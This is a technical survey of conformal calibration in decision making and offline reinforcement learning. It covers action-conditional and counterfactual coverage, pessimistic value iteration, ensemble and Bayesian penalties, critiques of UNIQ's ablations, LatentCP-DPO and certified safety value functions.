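In one test, a base station aimed a radio beam at a phone whose position it knew only roughly. Losses lay between 0 and 1, and the average loss in the worst fifth of cases had to be at most 0.25, with 95 per cent confidence. On 500 fresh sets of test data, a method based on value at risk exceeded this limit 53.4 per cent of the time, and the CVaR method never did. The value-at-risk method was not designed to meet this limit, so the comparison mainly shows how far the two goals differ.

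Controlling CVaR requires a known limit on the losses and much more data. With the test's 12,000 calibration cases, 30 thresholds and B = 5, the last term of the bound is about 0.08. With 1,000 cases it would be 0.28, which alone exceeds the target.

### The highest of ten bounds

In the X-ray example, all the actions share one prediction set. If that set contains the true condition, the certificate holds whichever action the agent takes. Giving each action its own bound removes this protection.

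Suppose that ten actions have the same true outcome and that each has a 90 per cent lower bound, with failures independent of each other. The agent takes the action with the highest bound. This bound is too high whenever at least one of the ten is too high, which happens with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A bound that holds 90 per cent of the time for any action fixed in advance therefore holds only 35 per cent of the time for the action the agent takes. Overestimation in Q-learning has the same cause.

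Selecting the candidate with the highest estimate makes its ordinary confidence interval less reliable, especially when the candidates' true means are close. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) computed ordinary 90 per cent intervals for the selected candidate in simulations. The intervals contained its true mean 0.85 per cent of the time when the candidates' true means were equal, 78 per cent when they differed moderately and 89 per cent when they differed greatly.

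The union-bound correction for ten candidate critics, which calibrates each one at α/10, also works for ten actions. But the corrected intervals can be less reliable when the wrong candidate is chosen, as Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate with one good candidate and several equally poor ones. Coverage was 98 per cent overall and 100 per cent when the good candidate was chosen, but only 81 per cent when a poor one was.

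Statisticians have developed intervals that are valid for each possible winner separately. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that these intervals can become infinitely long when the best candidates are close. One remedy limits their length with an interval that covers all the candidates at once, but *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) argues that such methods either give up the guarantee for each winner or meet it only approximately. Much of this work assumes normally distributed estimates, so it is not distribution-free.

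### A guarantee for each action taken

Even with a shared prediction set, the misses can all fall on one action. If α is 0.1 and an agent recommends surgery to ten of every hundred patients and tests to the rest, the certificate could fail for all ten surgical patients. In a related result for classifiers, *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) reports an error rate that was acceptable over all cases but too high among those selected because their prediction set had only one label.

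Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require

P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a ) ≥ 1 − α for every action a

Calibrating each group separately, as with the robot's wet and dry floors, does not work here without changes, because the groups themselves depend on the calibration. The calibration determines the prediction sets, and the agent uses those sets to choose which patients receive surgery. Widening the sets for surgery may move some patients to testing, which changes both groups.

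Zhu and colleagues extend RAC by replacing the single price β with a separate price λₐ for each action. For each calibration case and action, they compute the lowest price at which the true outcome would enter the set. They then choose all the prices together by minimising the loss used for quantile models, again including the new case with each possible outcome in turn. The prices determine the actions, and the actions determine which price applies to each case. For exchangeable cases the paper proves coverage of at least 1 − α for each action. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, coverage exceeds this target by at most

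(number of actions) / ( (n + 1) × P(the agent takes action a) )

With four actions, 2,000 calibration cases and an action the agent takes 2.72 per cent of the time, this allowance is about 0.07. A bound for a rare action can therefore be noticeably too cautious.

Under the stronger guarantee, the best sets always yield a permitted policy, but in theory it may not be the best permitted policy, unlike in Kiyani and colleagues' marginal form. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a specialised action that is excellent on a few easy cases and poor elsewhere. A policy not derived from sets could use the action only on the easy cases, but the set-based method may have to fall back on a safe default near the boundary between those cases and the rest.

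On the X-ray task with α = 0.05, the new method was the only one to reach its target for every action. It chose quarantine, the best action for patients with COVID-19, for 2.72 per cent of patients, while RAC and the other methods never chose it. Its certificates were slightly lower than RAC's on average. The average set grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 labels out of four, but most sets ruled out very little. A large set is sometimes correct, because when the agent orders tests with a certificate of 4, all four conditions meet that level and belong in the set.

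Zhu and colleagues' theory requires a finite list of actions and does not extend to CVaR. Like RAC, it also assumes that the action does not affect the outcome.

### When the action changes the outcome

A patient's condition on the day of the X-ray is the same whatever the doctor decides, but an email may cause a customer to visit a website, and a robot's route affects its return. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, give each action a its own outcome Y(a) and its own set C(x, a). The records show only the outcome of the action taken. As the ten-action example shows, it is not enough for each set to have its coverage separately. Zheng and Jin instead require

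P( Y(π(X)) ∈ C(X, π(X)) ) ≥ 1 − α

where π is the policy that results from applying the max-min rule to these same sets. They call this policy-coupled coverage. If the agent knows only that the sets satisfy it, the max-min rule again gives the best result in the least favourable case. The best sets of this kind also lose nothing compared with optimising the policy and its certificate directly.

The requirement is circular because changing the sets can change the policy, and therefore the outcomes that the sets have to cover. Zheng and Jin avoid this by fixing the policy before the final calibration. Their method splits the records into three parts and uses the first to train a model of each action's outcomes. It uses the second to choose a provisional β as RAC does, except that it relies on the model's estimate of coverage. This fixes the policy's action for each x.

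The third part supplies the calibration cases. Only records in which the behaviour policy took the same action as the new policy are useful, since the others do not show that action's outcome. Each useful record gets an importance weight of 1 divided by the probability with which the behaviour policy took that action. The method then raises β from zero, which lowers the certificates, until they hold for a fraction 1 − α of the total weight, with the new case counted as a failure. It builds the sets for the other actions so that their worst cases are no better than that of the action fixed earlier, so the max-min rule still selects that action. If the behaviour probabilities are known, the policy-coupled guarantee holds for any sample size.

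Calibrating on the chosen action makes the margin depend on how close the other actions are in value. Suppose that the estimates of the ten equal actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A 90 per cent lower bound for one action named in advance needs a margin of 1.28, and the union bound raises this to 2.33. With plenty of data, calibrating on the highest estimate gives almost the same margin, 2.31. But if one action is so much better that it nearly always has the highest estimate, the margin falls to about 1.28, while the union bound's margin stays at 2.33. However, this calibration can use only the records in which the behaviour policy took the action with the highest estimate, which is a tenth of them if that policy chose evenly among ten actions.

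Zheng and Jin simulated decisions with three actions and four outcomes, using 30,000 cases in each of 20 runs and values of α from 0.02 to 0.20. Their method's coverage stayed close to the target. RAC, which predicted outcomes without regard to the action, fell slightly short because its data reflected the behaviour policy's mixture of actions. A third method, which modelled each action's outcomes but omitted the calibration, also missed the target. Zheng and Jin's method also had the highest average certificates.

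They then used a marketing experiment that recorded whether 64,000 customers visited a website, after a random two thirds of them received an email. Sending an email had a utility of 0.90 if the customer visited and 0.10 if not, while sending none had utilities of 0.25 and 0.40. The new method's coverage was again close to the target, while RAC's was consistently above it, and the new method had higher average certificates than RAC at every α. For small α, the gain came from customers who received no email, because more of their sets contained only "no visit", which raises the certificate from 0.25 to 0.40. For larger α, it came from sending more emails, nearly always with a set that contained only "visit" and so a certificate of 0.90.

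These certificates are a poor measure of how well the emails worked. Suppose that every customer visits with probability 0.30 after an email and 0.15 without one, and that α is 0.2. If the agent emails no one and assigns every customer a certificate of 0.40, coverage is 0.85, which is 0.05 more than required. To maximise the average certificate, the agent uses up this 0.05 by emailing one customer in eleven and assigning those customers a certificate of 0.90. Overall coverage is then exactly 0.80, but the certificate fails for 70 per cent of the emailed customers. The emails raise the average certificate from 0.40 to 0.445 but lower the expected utility for the customers who receive them from about 0.38 to 0.34.

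The marketing comparison reports average certificates, not the utility that customers' visits produced, so it cannot show whether something similar happened there. Zhu and colleagues' requirement would rule out such emails, but their method does not apply when the email affects the visit. An engineer with enough data can at least measure coverage separately for each action.

### From one decision to many steps

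The one-step theory applies to a value function if the outcome is defined as the return from taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy. Each action's lower bound is Q̂(s, a) minus a margin, and the max-min rule chooses the action with the highest lower bound. Zheng and Jin's procedure can then calibrate the certificate for the chosen action if the recorded trips followed the same fixed policy after their first action. Otherwise, importance weights must also correct every later step.

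The guarantee covers only one use of the rule. If a robot applies the rule again at the next junction, it is no longer following the policy that produced the calibration returns. The original lower bound could then be too high if the later choices are worse than that policy's, or too cautious if they are better.

A robot that makes the risk-averse choice at every step can also fail to maximize the value at risk of its total reward. Suppose a robot receives two undiscounted rewards and must maximize the value at risk of their sum at α = 0.2. The first reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. For the second, the robot can take a safe 5 or a gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The gamble alone has a value at risk of 0, so a robot that maximizes value at risk at each step separately always takes the safe 5. Its total is then 5 or 15, with a value at risk of 5. If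 it instead gambles after a first reward of 0 and takes the safe 5 after a first reward of 10, its total is at least 12 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the value at risk is 12.

The best second action therefore depends on the reward already collected, even when the options are the same. An ordinary value function ignores past rewards because they don't change which action has the highest expected return. Alipour-vaezi and Khodadadian (2026) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* that exact planning for a quantile of the return has to track the episode's history, which takes a great deal of computation beyond small problems. They instead give the critic the reward so far as an extra input. The agent chooses actions by the average of several return quantiles just below the target level, which is less sensitive to estimation errors than a single quantile.

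The method was tested on a task in which a seller has up to ten chances to accept an offer. It came closer to the best achievable quantile than two standard algorithms did, but a method that learns an explicit model of the environment came closer still. The test included only three runs, and the learned quantiles have no coverage guarantee.

The one-step results apply to long tasks if each "action" is a complete policy fixed in advance. An engineer with three candidate policies could assign them at random to recorded trips and treat each trip's return as the outcome. Zheng and Jin's procedure would then choose a policy for each starting state and certify the return of the next trip. The policies may take any number of steps and depend on the history, since the calibration uses only complete returns. With three equally likely policies, about a third of the calibration trips would have used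 the policy that the procedure chooses. This approach suits a short list of candidates. Offline learning has to search a vast number of policies, and its algorithms usually apply pessimism during training instead.

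## Lower bounds in pessimistic offline learning

An offline learner that searches among many policies can guard against overrated ones by ranking them by a lower bound on their value instead of by the estimate. The proof that this works is one line long, but it requires the lower bounds to hold simultaneously for every policy the learner might choose. Conformal calibration does not guarantee this, so existing methods add assumptions or use calibration for something weaker than a lower bound on the value.

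### Why maximising a lower bound works

Write V(π) for the average return of policy π, and suppose that L(π) ≤ V(π) for every candidate policy. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest L. If π* is the best candidate, then

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) = V(π*) − [ V(π*) − L(π*) ]

The first step holds because L is a lower bound, and the second because π̂ maximises L. The bracketed term is the bound's slack at the best policy, and it limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one. Slack at other policies does not affect this limit, however poorly the data cover them.

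A learner that maximises the plain estimate has no such protection. If every estimate V̂(π) is within b(π) of the truth, the policy π̂ it selects can be worse than π* by as much as b(π*) + b(π̂), and it tends to select policies with a large b(π̂). Maximising L = V̂ − b instead changes this limit to 2b(π*).

The penalty repairs the two-action example from the first section, in which the dataset held N − 1 observations of the better action and one of the worse. Chen and colleagues subtract

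b = √( 2 ln(4A/δ) / n )

from each action's average, where A is the number of actions, n the number of observations of that action and δ the allowed probability that some bound fails. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.10 for the better action and 3.19 for the worse. The single observation of the worse action would have to exceed about 4.1 to mislead the learner, which happens in roughly one dataset in 45,000. Without the penalty it happened in about one in six.

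### A penalty in every Bellman update

Bounding each policy separately is hopeless in a task with many steps. With 100 states and 10 actions there are 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies but only 1,000 state-action pairs. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, therefore put a penalty on each pair and let the Bellman equation carry it to the policies. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step it computes

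Q̲(s, a) = T̂(s, a) − b(s, a),  V̲(s) = maxₐ Q̲(s, a)

where T̂(s, a) is the estimated average of the reward plus γV̲ at the next state. The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q̲. Jin and colleagues describe the penalty as an exploration bonus with its sign flipped, so the algorithm is the offline counterpart of the optimistic rules that add a bonus to rarely tried actions.

The penalty has to be at least as large as the error of T̂. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the condition out: with probability at least 1 − ξ,

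| T̂(s, a) − T(s, a) | ≤ b(s, a) for all (s, a)

where T is the same average under the true probabilities. The "for all" is inside the probability, so a single overrated pair breaks the condition.

Backward induction shows that, under the condition, Q̲ never exceeds the true value of the learned policy. After the last step, both are zero. If V̲ is a lower bound at the next step, then T(s, a) is at most the true value of taking a in s and then following the learned policy. Since T̂ − b is at most T, Q̲ is also a lower bound at the current step.

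The slack accumulates in the same way. Along the path of the best policy, each update adds at most 2b to the gap between the best value and V̲, which gives

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 E[ b(S₀, A₀) + γ b(S₁, A₁) + γ² b(S₂, A₂) + … ]

with states and actions generated by the best policy.

At the robot's junction, suppose the estimates for routes A and B are exact, and the penalties are 0.5 at the door, 0.2 for route A and 0.1 for route B. The door's lower bound is 8.5, so route A's is 1 + 0.9 × 8.5 − 0.2 = 8.45, while route B's is 8.9. The robot takes route B and loses 0.1 relative to route A, which is within the limit of 2 × 0.65 = 1.3. A third route has a true value of 4, but its only recorded trip returned 15. Its penalty of 12 gives it a lower bound of 3, so the robot does not take it. Without penalties, the robot would take this route and lose 5.1.

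Jin and colleagues say that pessimism eliminates a "spurious correlation" in which the same noise that raises an action's estimated value also makes the learner choose that action. For a class of problems with linear structure, they prove that their algorithm matches the best loss any method can guarantee, up to factors of the dimension and horizon.

How large b must be depends on what the engineer knows. For critics in table form with rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues compare two penalties. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

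1 / ( (1 − γ)√n )  and  √(v/n) + 1 / ( (1 − γ)n )

where n counts how often the pair occurs in the data and v is the variance of the estimated value at the next state. With γ = 0.99, n = 400 and a standard deviation of 4, the first is 5 and the second 0.45. Using the second, they prove that a learner comes within ε of the best value after about

S C* / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

recorded steps. S is the number of states. C* is the largest ratio, over state-action pairs, between how often the best policy visits the pair and how often it occurs in the data. If the data come from a near-expert policy, C* is close to 1. The learner does not need to know C*, and pairs that the best policy avoids do not enter it.

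### Joint coverage and what it costs

A conformal margin could serve as b without a variance formula or a table, but its coverage is only marginal, so the misses may all fall on state-action pairs that are rare in the data. A learner that maximises the bound will favour those pairs, just as the highest of ten lower bounds is the one most likely to be wrong.

The union bound restores joint coverage but requires much more calibration data. For 1,000 state-action pairs to have a joint coverage of 90 per cent, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. A finite conformal margin at that rate needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. Each pair needs its own cases, because a shared margin guarantees coverage only on average across pairs, so the total is about ten million. This requirement is hardest to meet for the pairs that make pessimism necessary, because they have hardly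 any data.

Lowering α is much easier for methods that assume more about the errors. For the average of bounded outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin proportional to √ln(1/α), so moving from α = 0.1 to α = 0.0001 only doubles it. For normal errors, the same change increases the margin from 1.28 to 3.72 standard errors. A conformal quantile has no formula for the tail, so the data must include the rare errors.

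The learner needs bounds at state-action pairs that it may visit later, but a recorded trajectory provides errors only for the pairs it contains. Scoring each calibration case by its largest error therefore does not help here, although it gave joint coverage over the steps of a trajectory.

The argument does not strictly need joint coverage, because the chain of inequalities uses the validity of L only at the chosen policy. However, that policy depends on the data and on L itself, so it is not known in advance. Once training has ended and the policy is fixed, fresh data can be used to compute a high-confidence lower bound on its value, such as that of Thomas and colleagues, without a union over policies. This bound does not show how close the policy is to the best one, because the learner did not maximise it.

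### Bounding the reward once

A learner that updates its values repeatedly needs a new set of bounds each time, and each set depends on the one before. The union bound must then cover every round as well as every state-action pair. With 100 rounds and 1,000 pairs, keeping the overall miss rate at 10% leaves each bound a miss rate of one in a million. Chen and colleagues avoid this stricter requirement for tabular value functions by proving the bounds only for values close to those the updates converge to.

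*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) penalises only the reward, and does so once before training rather than repeatedly. It then runs an ordinary algorithm on the lowered rewards. The motivating example is a brain implant for Parkinson's disease that records neural signals every second. The reward, a score for slowness of movement, arrives only every two minutes, so most recorded steps include the next state but no reward.

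The method fits a reward model to the labelled steps, uses the unlabelled ones to sharpen it, and gives every step the reward

R̂(s, a) − z Δ(s, a)

where Δ is an estimated standard error and z a quantile of the normal distribution. Leaving the transitions unpenalised is reasonable if the data say enough about them. The theory accordingly requires the labelled data to cover what the best policy does, and the labelled and unlabelled data together to cover what *any* policy might do. The second condition is one that full pessimism was designed to avoid, and abundant unlabelled data make it easier to meet.

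Each reward bound has to hold with probability 1 − α only on its own. The price appears in the limit on the expected loss, which contains the term

2α R_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, this term is 1,000, although no two policies can differ in value by more than 200. Bringing it down to 2 takes α = 0.0001, the same rate that the union bound demanded for 1,000 pairs. The normal quantile makes such a rate affordable (z rises from 1.96 to 3.89), but the bound then depends on the far tail of an approximation and is not distribution-free.

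Even so, separate bounds seem too weak for this theorem when there are many actions. Suppose a single decision offers one good action with reward 1, which the data determine almost exactly, and 1,000 others with mean reward 0 and one observation each. Each of those observations is 2 with probability 0.04 and slightly negative otherwise. If the learner uses each observation as the lower bound for its action, each bound is valid with probability 0.96. About 40 of the 1,000 bounds equal 2, so the learner takes one of those actions and loses 1 in expected reward. With γ close to 0, the α term is only 0.16, and the other terms vanish as data on the good action and unlabelled data accumulate. Shrinking α as the number of pairs grows would close the gap, but this amounts to using a union bound again.

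In the implant test, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues simulated a patient from models fitted to one volunteer's recordings, with 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations. Over 200 repetitions, the semi-pessimistic policy averaged a total reward of −1,124 (higher is better). The 2023 data-sharing method, which also penalises the Q-function, averaged −1,142, and filling in the missing rewards without any penalty gave −1,166. The simulated stimulation was random, so the data covered both actions well, which left little need for a penalty on the Q-function. In another simulation, full pessimism did better when the unlabelled data came from a nearly optimal policy and so contained few examples of other actions.

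### Ensemble and Bayesian penalties

Neural critics have no visit counts from which to compute a penalty, and even where counts exist, theory fixes the penalty only up to a constant. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) found pessimistic value iteration highly sensitive to this constant in a toy problem. Practical methods usually take the penalty from an ensemble or a Bayesian posterior.

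SAC-N, a standard ensemble method, trains N critics and uses the smallest of their estimates in the Bellman target. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed around a common mean, the smallest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below that mean for ten critics and 2.25 for fifty. The ensemble size therefore also controls how pessimistic the targets are, and going from ten critics to fifty lowers every target by another 0.7 standard deviations with no new data. EDAC refines SAC-N by adding a training term that diversifies how the critics' estimates change with the action, so that the estimates differ more for unfamiliar actions.

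The minimum of the critics' estimates is a lower bound only if the critics disagree enough wherever they are wrong, because taking the minimum does not remove an error they all share. The main practical drawback is the computation required. *UNIQ* reports that EDAC with 50 critics uses 51 networks and 1,225 pairwise gradient comparisons per training step.

Chatterjee (2026), in *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)*, builds the lower bound from a posterior distribution over both a model of the environment and the critic:

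Q̲(s, a) = posterior mean − β × posterior standard deviation

If the posterior is normal, β = 1.28 gives 90 per cent probability for one pair and β = 3.72 gives the same probability jointly for 1,000 pairs. Joint pessimism again requires only a modest increase, here to about three times the β, as long as the posterior is accurate far out in its tail. That accuracy depends on the prior, the model of the environment and the variational approximation, which replaces the intractable posterior with a simpler distribution and often understates the spread.

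Another weakness is that the posterior gives more weight to critics with small squared Bellman residuals, which do not bound value error. Perhaps for such reasons, the method combines the lower bound with a penalty for moving the policy away from an estimate of the behaviour policy, and limits how far the policy moves in one update. Chatterjee gives a theorem that, for finite problems, the penalised values lie below the true ones with high probability. The offline test uses 3,030 recorded steps of CartPole, a two-action task in which a cart balances a pole.

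An ensemble makes fewer explicit assumptions than the Bayesian method and needs no model of the environment, but its spread has no guaranteed relation to a probability. The Bayesian bound holds with a stated probability, conditional on all the model's assumptions, but it requires fitting a model of the environment as well as the critic.

### UNIQ: a conformal quantile as a scale

The spread of an ensemble also has no natural unit, which *UNIQ* addresses with conformal calibration. The method extends implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. IQL fits V̂(s) to an expectile of the Q-values of recorded actions. The expectile at level τ minimises a squared loss that gives weight τ to values above it and 1 − τ to values below. If the recorded actions in a state have Q-values of 0 and 10 equally often, the expectile is 10τ, which equals the mean of 5 at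 τ = 0.5 and rises to 9 at τ = 0.9. A higher τ therefore brings V̂(s) closer to the value of the best recorded action. IQL uses one τ for all states, while UNIQ lowers it where the critics disagree.

1. Train three value estimates at each of the levels 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The standard deviation of the three at level 0.7 is the disagreement σ(s).
2. Every 5,000 training steps, compute the absolute Bellman residuals of the average level-0.7 estimate on a held-out fifth of the data. Their 90 per cent conformal quantile is q̂.
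3. Set u(s) = σ(s)/q̂ and choose the expectile

   τ(s) = 0.5 + (τ_max − 0.5) / ( 1 + e^{5(u(s) − 1)} )

With τ_max = 0.9, this gives 0.87 at u = 0.5, 0.70 at u = 1 and 0.50 at u = 2. The method then trains Q̂ towards the penalised target r + γ[ V̄(s′) − κσ(s′) ], where V̄ is the average level-0.7 estimate.

At the moment of calibration, the quantile q̂ covers the residuals of new steps drawn from the same data. The UNIQ paper calls q̂ an "environment-adaptive scale factor rather than a per-state conformal guarantee", but an appendix argues that u(s) exceeds 1 with probability at most 0.1 in states like the recorded ones. This does not follow, because q̂ bounds residuals, not disagreement between critics. In the task that gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, three critics that predict 0, 10 and 20 everywhere have a standard deviation of 8.2, but their average is exactly right and has no residual,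 so u is enormous in every state.

The quantile q̂ does not appear in the penalty κσ either. In the main text's algorithm, it affects only the value network used to weight recorded actions when the policy is fitted. The weight of an action is exp( 3(Q̂ − V̂) ), so lowering V̂(s) multiplies the weights of all actions in s by the same factor. This changes how much the state counts in training but not the relative weights of its actions. The pessimism in the Bellman target comes from κ, which the engineer sets for each task (0 for two of the nine benchmark tasks and 0.5 for the rest). The appendix describes a second version, in which the adaptive expectile also alters the ensemble and, through it, the targets.

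Those tasks come from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, and use recorded data from three simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. UNIQ averaged 85.2 against 81.6 for IQL, and scored higher on all nine tasks, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with two critics, averaged 89.7, and EDAC averaged 92.9. The case for UNIQ is based on its low memory use rather than on having the best scores. Its peak memory was 250 megabytes, against an estimated 2,500 for EDAC.

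The ablations, each run once on four of the tasks, provide weaker evidence for calibration than the paper suggests. "Hopper replay" is a dataset recorded while a one-legged robot was still learning.

| Version | κ | Hopper replay | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | set per task | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Full method | 0.5 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
| Full method | 1 | 13.7 | 48.0 |
| No conformal scaling | 1 | 16.1 | 45.2 |
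| Fixed expectile | 1 | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| No penalty, first run | 0 | 59.3 | 56.1 |
| No penalty, second run | 0 | 58.1 | 57.7 |

The main text concludes that conformal scaling is critical on replay data because the score is 16.1 without it and 59.3 with the full method. But an appendix shows that the 16.1 came from a run with κ = 1, where the full method scored 13.7. At equal κ, scaling raised the score by 2.8 points on average, and the adaptive expectile lowered it by about one. These differences are small compared with the noise, since the two runs without a penalty have the same listed settings but differ by 7.8 points on one of the other tasks. κ has the clearest effect in the table. Three of the four scores behind the full method's 59.4 exactly match the κ = 1 runs, although the paper gives κ = 0.5 for those tasks.

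The Hopper replay score also differs between the main results, where it is 101.6 averaged over three random seeds, and the ablation, where it is 59.3 for one of those seeds. Neither the text nor the appendices explain the gap. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because if that seed had scored 59.3 in the main experiment, the other two would have needed to average about 123, and no method in the paper's comparison scores above 112 on any Hopper task. Scores are lower in the ablation than in the main results on all four tasks. Shorter training runs could explain this, since the Hopper replay score in the main experiment stayed low until about 700,000 of the million steps, but the paper does not mention any.

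### LatentCP-DPO: calibrated preferences

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, connect conformal sets to pessimistic training more tightly, for a different kind of offline data. Developers of language models collect human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers the first response with probability

1 / (1 + e^{−u})

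where u is the difference between the rewards of the two responses. Nobody observes u. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judgements directly, treating the change in a response's log-probability relative to a reference model as its reward, up to a scale factor. With few judgements it can overfit, because a single recorded preference pushes the implied probability towards 1.

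Liu and colleagues calibrate on the observable judgements. They train a pilot model on some of the labelled comparisons and score each of the others by how improbable its recorded preference is under the pilot model. A conformal quantile of these scores, at miss rate α′, gives a set for each new pair that contains "first", "second", both or neither. They then convert this set into one for the hidden difference u, which contains every u under which the judgement would fall in the conformal set with probability at least 1 − α′/α, where α > α′.

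Coverage follows from Markov's inequality. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the probability that a judgement falls outside its set averages at most α′ over new pairs, so it exceeds α′/α for at most a fraction α of pairs. The true u therefore lies in its set with probability at least 1 − α. If the model's preference probabilities are off by Δ on average, the miss rate can rise to α(1 + Δ/α′). With α = 0.2 and α′ = 0.05, an average error of 0.05 doubles the maximum miss rate to 0.4. The guarantee is marginal over pairs and depends on the preference model, so it is weaker than the distribution-free guarantee for the judgements themselves.

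The final model trains on unlabelled prompts and responses. For each pair, it maximises the expected log-likelihood of the judgement under the least favourable u in the set. With α = 0.2 and α′ = 0.05, a set that contains only "first" allows any preference probability of at least 0.75, and the objective is highest when the model implies exactly 0.75. If the set contains both answers, the target is 0.5, so uncertainty weakens a preference but does not reverse it.

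This differs from the pessimism at the start of the section because the worst-case likelihood is not a lower bound on the policy's value, so the one-line argument doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues instead bound the average error of the implied reward differences, then convert that into a bound on the loss in value, where value includes a penalty for departing from the reference model. Marginal coverage can help control the average error. However, the conversion multiplies this error by a coefficient that measures how informative the comparisons are about responses from *every* policy in the class, so the theorem loses the main advantage of pessimism, which is that the data need to cover only the best policy.

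The limit on the loss has one term for the best policy the class can represent, one that shrinks as unlabelled prompts accumulate, and a conformal term that does not. The conformal term includes (α′/α)² and grows with the share of pairs whose set fails to single out one answer. A second theorem shows that this last part is no artefact of the proof. For α′ < α/2, Liu and colleagues construct a problem in which the best policy is in the class and the comparisons are informative, and yet, for some pilot samples, the loss is at least

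c [ d/n + (1 − 2α′/α)² ( α′ + 1/m ) ]

with probability at least 1/16. Here n is the number of unlabelled examples, m the number of calibration comparisons, d the complexity of the policy class and c a positive constant. As n grows the first term vanishes and the second stays. The source of such a bias is easy to see in the example above. If people prefer the first response 97 per cent of the time and the set contains only "first", the objective still aims for 75 per cent, however many prompts it trains on.

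In simulations with known rewards, the loss also fell as unlabelled examples were added and then levelled off above zero. When the conformal constraint was dropped, the worst case ranged over all possible preferences and the loss was higher at every sample size. The calibrated sets therefore removed some needless caution.

The gains on real data were small. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on human-style rankings of six responses per prompt, using a version of the method for full rankings. They measured how many of the 720 possible rankings a conformal set had to include to reach a given coverage. The sets were 2.8 per cent smaller than with ordinary DPO, averaged over three training seeds, and the models picked the preferred response of a pair about equally often (66.6 against 66.5 per cent). These runs used α = 0.30 and α′ = 0.20, a ratio of two thirds. For pairwise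 judgements, a ratio that high would set the objective's target preference probability to 0.5 even when the conformal set contained a single answer.

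## Correcting learned safety value functions

An offline learner has to bound values that its data may contain little information about. An engineer with a good simulator has an advantage, because they can start it in any state, run a controller and observe the result as often as they like. Several recent methods use such simulations to correct critics that estimate how safe a state is. Their guarantees reach levels such as 99.999 per cent, but hold only for the simulated system and for states drawn in a particular way.

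### The smallest margin along a trajectory

Let h(x) measure how far state x is from failure, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle. It is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failure states. The margin of a trajectory that starts in x is the smallest value along it:

J(x) = minₜ h(xₜ)

The margin of a trajectory is the smallest gap between the system and an obstacle, so gaps of 5, 2 and 4 metres give a margin of 2 metres. A single collision makes the margin zero or negative, whatever happens afterwards. The safety value V(x) is the largest margin that any controller can achieve from state x. If V(x) is positive, some controller can keep the system safe; otherwise, failure is unavoidable. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the branch of control theory that computes V.

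The safety value is not an expected sum of rewards, but it satisfies a similar equation:

V(x) = min{ h(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) }

where f(x, u) is the state that follows x under control u. Classical solvers compute V on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. DeepReach, a widely used alternative, trains a neural network to make the residual of the continuous-time equation small. Like Bellman residuals, these residuals can mislead. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, warn that the loss can look low while the values are far off. In their tests, DeepReach learned a physically impossible value function even for a drone that moves only up and down.

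Safety value functions are easier to calibrate than value functions for returns. If the simulator is deterministic, one run gives the controller's margin exactly, with no random variation to separate from the critic's error. The engineer can run the same controller that the robot will use, so calibration requires no importance weights. Only overestimates are dangerous, so a one-sided bound is enough. Because no controller can achieve a margin above V(x), a safe run proves that its starting state was safe.

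### Counting failures in a proposed safe set

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, certify a set of states instead of a margin for each prediction. The engineer picks a threshold c and proposes as safe every state with V̂(x) > c. The next step is to draw N states independently from this set, run the learned controller from each, and count the k runs that fail. If a fraction ε of the set led to failure, the probability of seeing at most k failures would be

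Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

The engineer finds the ε at which this sum equals β, the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. The unsafe fraction of the set is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − β.

With no failures the sum is (1 − ε)ᴺ, so N has to be about ln(1/β)/ε. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which makes ln(1/β) about 36.8. For ε = 10⁻⁵ this requires 3,684,118 runs. N is much less sensitive to β than to ε. Allowing β = 10⁻⁸ would only halve the number of runs, while a tenfold smaller ε would require ten times as many.

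An earlier method by the same researchers accepted only sets with no observed failures, so one badly overrated state could force the threshold up and exclude a large safe region. Under the binomial bound, one failure in 3,684,118 runs raises ε only from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

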